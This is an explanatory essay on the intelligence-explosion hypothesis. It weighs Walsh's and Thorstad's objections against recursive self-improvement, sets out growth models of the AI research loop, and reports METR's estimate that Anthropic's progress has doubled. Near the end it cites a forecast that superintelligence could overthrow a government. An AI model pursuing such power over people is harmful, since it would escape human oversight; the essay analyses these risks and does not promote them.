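Walsh's argument from diminishing returns bears on the amplification premise. He observes that AI systems usually improve quickly at first and then become very hard to improve further. A machine could improve itself infinitely often and still never pass some bound. Walsh gives the example of a system in which each gain is half the last, and says it can never do more than double its intelligence. That is true only if the first gain is at most half the starting level. If it is exactly half, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2. If the first gain equals the starting level, intelligence triples. If it is a tenth of the starting level, the total rise is 20 per cent.

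In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answered Walsh point by point. He noted that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … does. This is correct, but the series grows so slowly that a hundredfold rise takes more than 10⁴² generations if the gains are these fractions of the starting level.

Percentage gains behave differently because they compound. The table gives intelligence as a multiple of its starting level.

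| Gain in successive generations (per cent) | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10, … | 2.6 | about 13,800 | none |
| 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, … | 1.21 | 1.21 | about 1.21 |
| 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5, … | 1.33 | 1.67 | none |
| 100, 50, 33.3, 25, … | 11 | 101 | none |

The absence of a limit may matter little. Of the two series that both begin with gains of 10 and then 5 per cent, one soon levels off, while the other has no limit but needs more than 10¹⁹ generations to rise a hundredfold. The first two generations alone are not enough to tell them apart.

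If successive gains are 100, 50, 33.3 per cent and so on, intelligence rises from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, and reaches 100 after 99 generations. The proportionality thesis is false in this case, because a machine twice as intelligent as its maker produces a successor only 1.5 times as intelligent as itself, but the machines still become superintelligent. The thesis is therefore sufficient for Chalmers's conclusion but not necessary, and a critic has to show that gains shrink quickly, not just that they shrink.

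Neither Walsh nor Yampolskiy estimates the rate. Yampolskiy says it is "just as possible" that returns will not diminish, since a better machine may make more valuable discoveries, but he gives no evidence for equal odds. He had predicted in 2015 that improvements would become rarer and smaller after an initial phase.

### Skill at a task and skill at improvement

Walsh argues that the ability to do a task differs from the ability to get better at it, and he considers this "meta-intelligence" argument one of the strongest. He directs it at the extension premise, specifically at Chalmers's remark that people will probably soon improve any learning algorithm that produces human-level AI. But it is a bigger problem for the amplification premise, which requires machines to do the improving.

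Walsh's evidence was that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but the speech systems had done nothing to improve deep learning. In a later book, *2062*, excerpted in Scroll.in, he gives the example of Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu that learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people do but still takes as long to learn the task as it ever did. Walsh finds the same pattern in people, whose IQ scores have risen only slowly over a century. In the 2016 version of his paper, he also claimed that people use only a fraction of their brains' capabilities, but he dropped this claim from the 2017 version.

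Yampolskiy replies that a machine better than people in every domain would also be better at AI research. That follows from the definition, as it did for Good, but it doesn't establish how much better the machine's successor would be. Yampolskiy calls this objection probably the strongest of Walsh's, because nobody knows whether a superintelligent system could improve intelligence further.

Part of Walsh's evidence is now out of date, because language models, unlike speech recognisers, can write software. According to *An Era When AI Develops AI* (Jeong, 2026), a Korean news report, AI's share of the approved code at the AI company Anthropic rose from under 10 per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. So AI systems now help to build their successors, but that doesn't make each one a proportionately better designer than the last. Walsh's point about learning also still has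 some force. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that current models lack basic learning capabilities and are less productive as a result, even though he expects superintelligence by 2030.

Walsh's "anthropocentric" argument is that nothing makes human intelligence the point at which runaway improvement begins. He also asks whether a machine would have to pass the intelligence of an average person or of the cleverest person who ever lived. In *2062* he argues that the tipping point is unlikely to be below the human level, since people could then probably simulate a machine at that point and start the process today. But it could be far above the human level, and people might be unable to build a machine that reaches it. This is an objection to the first step of amplification, because building an AI+ would show that people can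 design something more intelligent than themselves, but not that the AI+ can do the same.

Yampolskiy's answer relies on the Church–Turing thesis, according to which a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what an idealised computer can. On this view, human intelligence is special because it is universal. But the thesis sets no limit on how long a computation takes. Nobody expects a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory to start an intelligence explosion, although it would be universal in the same sense.

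In the "fast-thinking dog" argument, Walsh says that a dog with a faster brain still wouldn't play chess, so faster hardware alone won't produce intelligence. Yampolskiy answers that a dog might learn chess if it had thousands of years of training, and that speed raises IQ scores because the tests have time limits. Chalmers doesn't need either reply, since he doesn't count speed as intelligence. Walsh's argument is relevant to the speed explosion, but the machines there can already design computers, so making them faster produces more design work per year even though it gives them no new abilities.

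### Limits on intelligence and computation

Walsh also argues that intelligence may have limits, either from physics or from the way complex systems behave. He compares them to Dunbar's number, a limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships per person that researchers inferred from primates' brain and group sizes. He grants that there is no reason to think people are near the limit, but sees equally little reason to think it is far above them. Yampolskiy thinks it may be too distant to matter. A limit would defeat the amplification premise only if it lay below AI++, and neither writer estimates whether it does.

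The argument from computational complexity is that some problems get harder faster than machines improve. If a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle a problem only about ten units larger in the same time. Other problems are undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case. These limits mainly affect the link between design skill and other abilities, since a machine might become a far better designer but barely improve at certain kinds of planning. They would be an objection to the amplification premise only if designing better AI were itself such a problem, and Walsh doesn't argue that it is.

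Yampolskiy rightly says that a superintelligence needn't solve undecidable problems. He also suggests that quantum computers might avoid most of the limits. That is too optimistic, because they can't solve undecidable problems either. Walsh concedes that many of the results concern worst cases and that AI often does well with approximate methods.

### Whether ideas get harder to find

Thorstad supports his case against the growth assumptions with data on research productivity. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 drugs approved by the US regulator in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop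 yields fell by 15 per cent.

Computer chips are the most relevant case. Moore's law says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in the industry fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Companies kept the doublings going by putting far more people and money into research. Thorstad argues that AI researchers won't solve this problem, because good ideas are scarce whoever is looking for them. Walsh cites a similar idea, the "complexity brake", from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who wrote that scientists need more specialised knowledge the deeper they go into a natural system.

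The evidence that research gets harder is strong, but it doesn't settle whether an explosion would stall. Thorstad's claim is about how much a fixed amount of research yields, and AI could greatly increase the amount of research. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort needed to maintain that pace rose only 18-fold. If research effort had grown in proportion to transistor counts, progress would have accelerated, but effort grew more slowly because the researchers were human. AI researchers run on chips, so more computing power can mean more research, though probably not in proportion.

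Thorstad also uses the chip data against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains this formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the design effort applied, weighted by quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom supposed that a system's capacity doubled every 18 months under constant effort. This implies that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, and once the machine adds its own growing effort, intelligence becomes infinite 18 months later. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant, and that doubling the number of transistors does not double intelligence. Both points are correct, and they remove the historical support that Bostrom drew from Moore's law for falling recalcitrance.

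### Bottlenecks and physical constraints

Progress can also slow because one part of a process is hard to improve. In Thorstad's example, nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can be made faster and the rest can't, so the whole can run at most ten times as fast. In AI, he expects the slow parts to include mining, building factories and generating electricity. Search methods and neural networks may also be close to their best possible performance, though he doesn't measure how close.

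Bottlenecks are a stronger objection to Chalmers's time limit than to his claim about design. If they limited the speed-up to tenfold, 30 years of progress would still take only three. That would be too slow for the explosion within days that some advocates expect, but not for one within decades.

Physical constraints could be a stronger objection. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that denser circuits risk overheating, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He infers that any way of improving AI will eventually meet similar obstacles, and that growth will slow while engineers look for alternatives. This is plausible for any single technology, but it doesn't show that the obstacles come before superintelligence.

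### Computing power and performance

Thorstad's last argument is that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance. He relies on a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and underground oil reservoir modelling. He adds that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

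Progress in chess and Go is weaker evidence than it looks because its apparent rate depends on the scale used to measure it. On the usual Elo scale for rating players, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points several times in a row multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about ten each time, so the same improvement is linear in rating points and exponential in odds.

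Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and said that nobody had. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, are now such a measure. This weakens his claim that performance rises only linearly, but exponential growth in performance can still be less than proportionate to the growth in computing power, as it would be if developers used four times as much computing power for each doubling of the time horizon. Thorstad also says that, on the leading estimates, the scaling laws relating a model's errors to its size, data and computing power fall short of the proportionality that Chalmers needs.

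### The burden of proof

All of this matters more if the hypothesis is improbable to begin with. Thorstad argues that it is, because it predicts very fast growth sustained over several orders of magnitude, and rapid growth often levels off. In 1960, for example, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which world population became infinite in 2026, but the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has it leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

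The amount of evidence needed depends on the version of the hypothesis. Bostrom thought an explosion would probably take between minutes and years, a claim that needs strong evidence. Chalmers's version is more modest, requiring a hundredfold rise in 30 years, or growth of about 17 per cent a year. Thorstad considers exponential growth often too slow to count as an explosion. He notes that intelligence would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold even if it doubled every two years, but this rate would be fast enough for Chalmers's version.

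Thorstad still held his view in October 2025, when he recorded an interview for Haimes's podcast episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He complained that some people now defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis, in which AI reaches the human level without accelerating growth or rising far beyond that level. He considers this a different claim that needs its own discussion. He declined to forecast AI progress, and remarked that sceptics had embarrassed themselves by saying AI would never do things that it did six months later. He acknowledged that the research group Epoch AI had a mathematical model that challenged his conclusion, and that people at the funder Open Philanthropy had tried to build others, but said that critics had seldom answered him with such models.

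## When the improvement loop speeds up: growth models and measurements

Economists and AI researchers published several mathematical models of the improvement loop in 2025 and 2026. A common starting point is the equation

dA/dt = k × A^r,

where A is the capability or efficiency of AI, dA/dt is how fast A rises, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent r measures how strongly the present level of A affects further progress, and it turns Chalmers's proportionality thesis into a number that researchers can try to estimate.

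### What r means

If r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. If r is between 0 and 1, the yearly increase gets larger, but the percentage growth falls. If r is 1, the percentage growth is constant, so A grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, the percentage growth keeps rising, and A reaches infinity in a finite time.

If each generation takes a year and adds k × A^r to capability A, a successor is 1 + k × A^(r−1) times as capable as its designer. The proportionality thesis requires that this ratio never fall as A rises, so r must be at least 1. A lower r doesn't rule out superintelligence. With r = 0 and k = 1, for example, capability grows as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and eventually reaches a hundred times its starting level.

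Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models arrive at a value for r. They begin with a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which L researchers improve a technology at a rate proportional to

L^λ × A^(1−β).

The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) is above 0, because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is below 1, so growth can't even be exponential. But if the researchers are AI programs on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency lets a company run twice as many. L then rises in proportion to A, and

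r = 1 + λ − β.

So r exceeds 1 whenever λ exceeds β. If λ is 0.5, for example, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by 41 per cent. Growth then accelerates as long as doubling A makes further percentage gains less than 41 per cent harder. Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find concerns β, so it can't determine r without an estimate of λ.

In these models, A usually stands for efficiency, not intelligence, so the number of AI researchers explodes, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". He regards it as a rough lower bound, because the same researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, but he notes that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion.

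### Growth without infinity

In the equation above, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. If dA/dt equals A × log(A), for instance, A eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at all times. Such cases are rare in continuous models but become the norm once a model accounts for the time each improvement cycle takes.

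If A grows continuously at a rate of A squared per year, starting from A = 1, then A = 1/(1 − t), with t in years. A reaches 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven months and 100 about four days before the end of the year, when it becomes infinite. This assumes that every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next one. If each new system instead takes a year to build, A still grows very fast, from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1806 and about 3.3 million over five years, but it always stays finite.

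Growth can become infinite in a finite period only if the loop runs infinitely many times in that period, so the generation times must shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Halving the generation time with each run is enough, as in the speed explosion. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit. Ord proves that when the total time is finite, even ever smaller gains produce infinite growth, provided that they add up without limit. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, growth cannot become infinite in a finite period, however large the gains are.

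Ord thinks there is very likely a floor on generation times. He estimates that a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology would take decades to develop, and a better way of training a large model would take months. An AI system can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that affects only a small part of what makes the model good at research. He considers it plausible that progress will accelerate while generation times shrink, settle into faster exponential growth, and finally level off. With gains of 10 per cent per generation, cutting the generation time from a year to a month would raise annual growth from 10 to about 214 per cent. The 49 generations needed for a hundredfold rise would then take about four years.

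An explosion in Good's sense therefore doesn't require growth to become infinite. Good claimed only that machines would leave human intelligence "far behind", and the sequence of yearly steps exceeds a hundredfold increase in its fourth year. Ord adds that AI could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times as fast, since each year would then bring a decade's progress.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

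In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in finite time. They mainly study a weaker outcome, *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up while outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute stay fixed. They quote Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and reply that there may not be one even if machines can do all of the design work, because ideas may become harder to find or the loop may hit a bottleneck.

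Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the other inputs stay the same. (In the growth equation, r is the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A.) Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given capability. Better algorithms make more capable models, which add to research effort, which improves the algorithms. The product of the proportional effects at each step gives the effect of one trip round this loop. If it exceeds 1, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of more than 1 per cent.

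Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last factor at 6.5, using the exponential of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to measure capability. On that scale, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 index points. For the loop to speed up, the remaining factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra index point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition would be met if switching to it made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

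Their rough estimate is a productivity gain of 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is 9 per cent per point when compounded over 16 points. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same period.

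The 9 per cent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is rising. If the first eight points had added only 1 per cent each, the last eight would have added almost 18 per cent each, and the loop would already be over the threshold. But they also think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a gain on engineers' tasks usually means a smaller gain for research as a whole. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code was as good as before, though some METR colleagues disagree. A doubling over 16 points would average about 4 per cent a point.

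The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold, which would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold from their estimate of 9 per cent to between 7 and 8 per cent. Other evidence would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than threefold. Algorithmic improvements have also tended to help large training runs more than small ones, so they may achieve less if computing power stops growing. The calibration is more useful for identifying what companies should measure than for deciding whether the loop sustains itself now.

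### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop needs only the capabilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these *narrow*, and distinguish them from the *broad* capabilities that matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones doing so, which is the correlation obstacle Chalmers described in 2010. Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow capabilities to accelerate first, in work where a computer can easily check the result, such as software, games and mathematics.

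Even a narrow acceleration could be brief, because the parts of training that AI can't improve would limit overall progress, as in Thorstad's bottleneck example. Cunningham and colleagues also report a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. METR estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, with returns that diminished much more slowly than the agents' did. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about agents in general.

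### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and thinking are close substitutes, a company with millions of AI researchers can make do with few experiments by choosing them carefully. If the two are complements, the extra researchers will mostly wait for chips. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

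Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can substitute between research compute and staff. They used spending data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. They examined how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A company that shifts strongly towards the cheaper input is treating the two as substitutes.

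This first specification gave an elasticity of 2.58, so computing power would not block an explosion. The second specification counts the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Computing power has become cheaper, but the largest models have grown so much that the cost of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. This specification gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

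Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is above 1, better software alone could cause an explosion, provided ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, a software-only explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The data are not enough to choose between the two specifications. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction was different but constant, the estimates would not be affected, but if it changed over time, both could be wrong. The first result also depends heavily on how they calculated the price of computing power. A different method gave 0.89, with a standard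 error of about 0.1, instead of 2.58. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 2.58 is above the threshold of 1 in their own theory and 0.89 is below it.

### Measurements of the loop

In late November 2025, El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had ever observed the process Good described. According to El Louadi, no system had shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement, and experiments designed to produce it had yielded modest gains for one or two cycles before levelling off. El Louadi also wrote that human researchers had designed every major new architecture since 2023, and that yearly research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The MMLU comparison proves little, because gains have to shrink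 as scores approach 100 per cent. The point about autonomy is stronger, but a loop can speed up while people still do part of the work.

The best evidence that the loop has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

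The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR tentatively judges that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

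Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe what Anthropic had removed. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the 80 per cent figure is an informed guess by people who saw the data.

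### Why faster progress is not enough

If AI tools make researchers twice as productive and then stop getting better at research, progress becomes twice as fast and stays at that speed. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the speed keeps rising while inputs such as staff and chips stay fixed, and METR did not observe a company with fixed inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that leading AI companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. AI tools run on those chips, so even if AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, the acceleration might not have continued without new chips.

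Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes the distinction precise with a quantity that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χ × a / σ.

Here, a is the boost that better AI could give to later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that boost that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. In Burtsev's basic model, more staff and more chips speed up progress without changing R. Rapid progress can therefore occur with R below 1, and R can rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. The length of the cycle also limits the pace. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 50% every six months.

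Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview may be an example of fast progress without the improvement loop. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's jump in capability, quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic based this claim on interviews with the researchers and conceded that it could hardly substantiate it in public.

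Even a reliable measurement of R, or of the three-factor product, would describe only the present. Ord points out that whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress, which no measurement over a limited range can reveal. The same problem affects more modest explosions, because a loop above the threshold today can fall below it once the easy improvements run out.

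### Current forecasts

Forecasts therefore depend heavily on judgement. In a 2025 METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8 per cent.

Forecasts of superintelligence varied widely in November 2026. The podcaster Patel expected it by 2030, but he writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would probably have said it was at least most of a decade away. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

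Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil puts the chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years at 10 to 20 per cent, and Patel gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. Erdil doubts that the loop could make AI many orders of magnitude more efficient on a fixed stock of chips before it stalls. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of a software-only singularity in that period above 50 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects progress to accelerate a lot after that.
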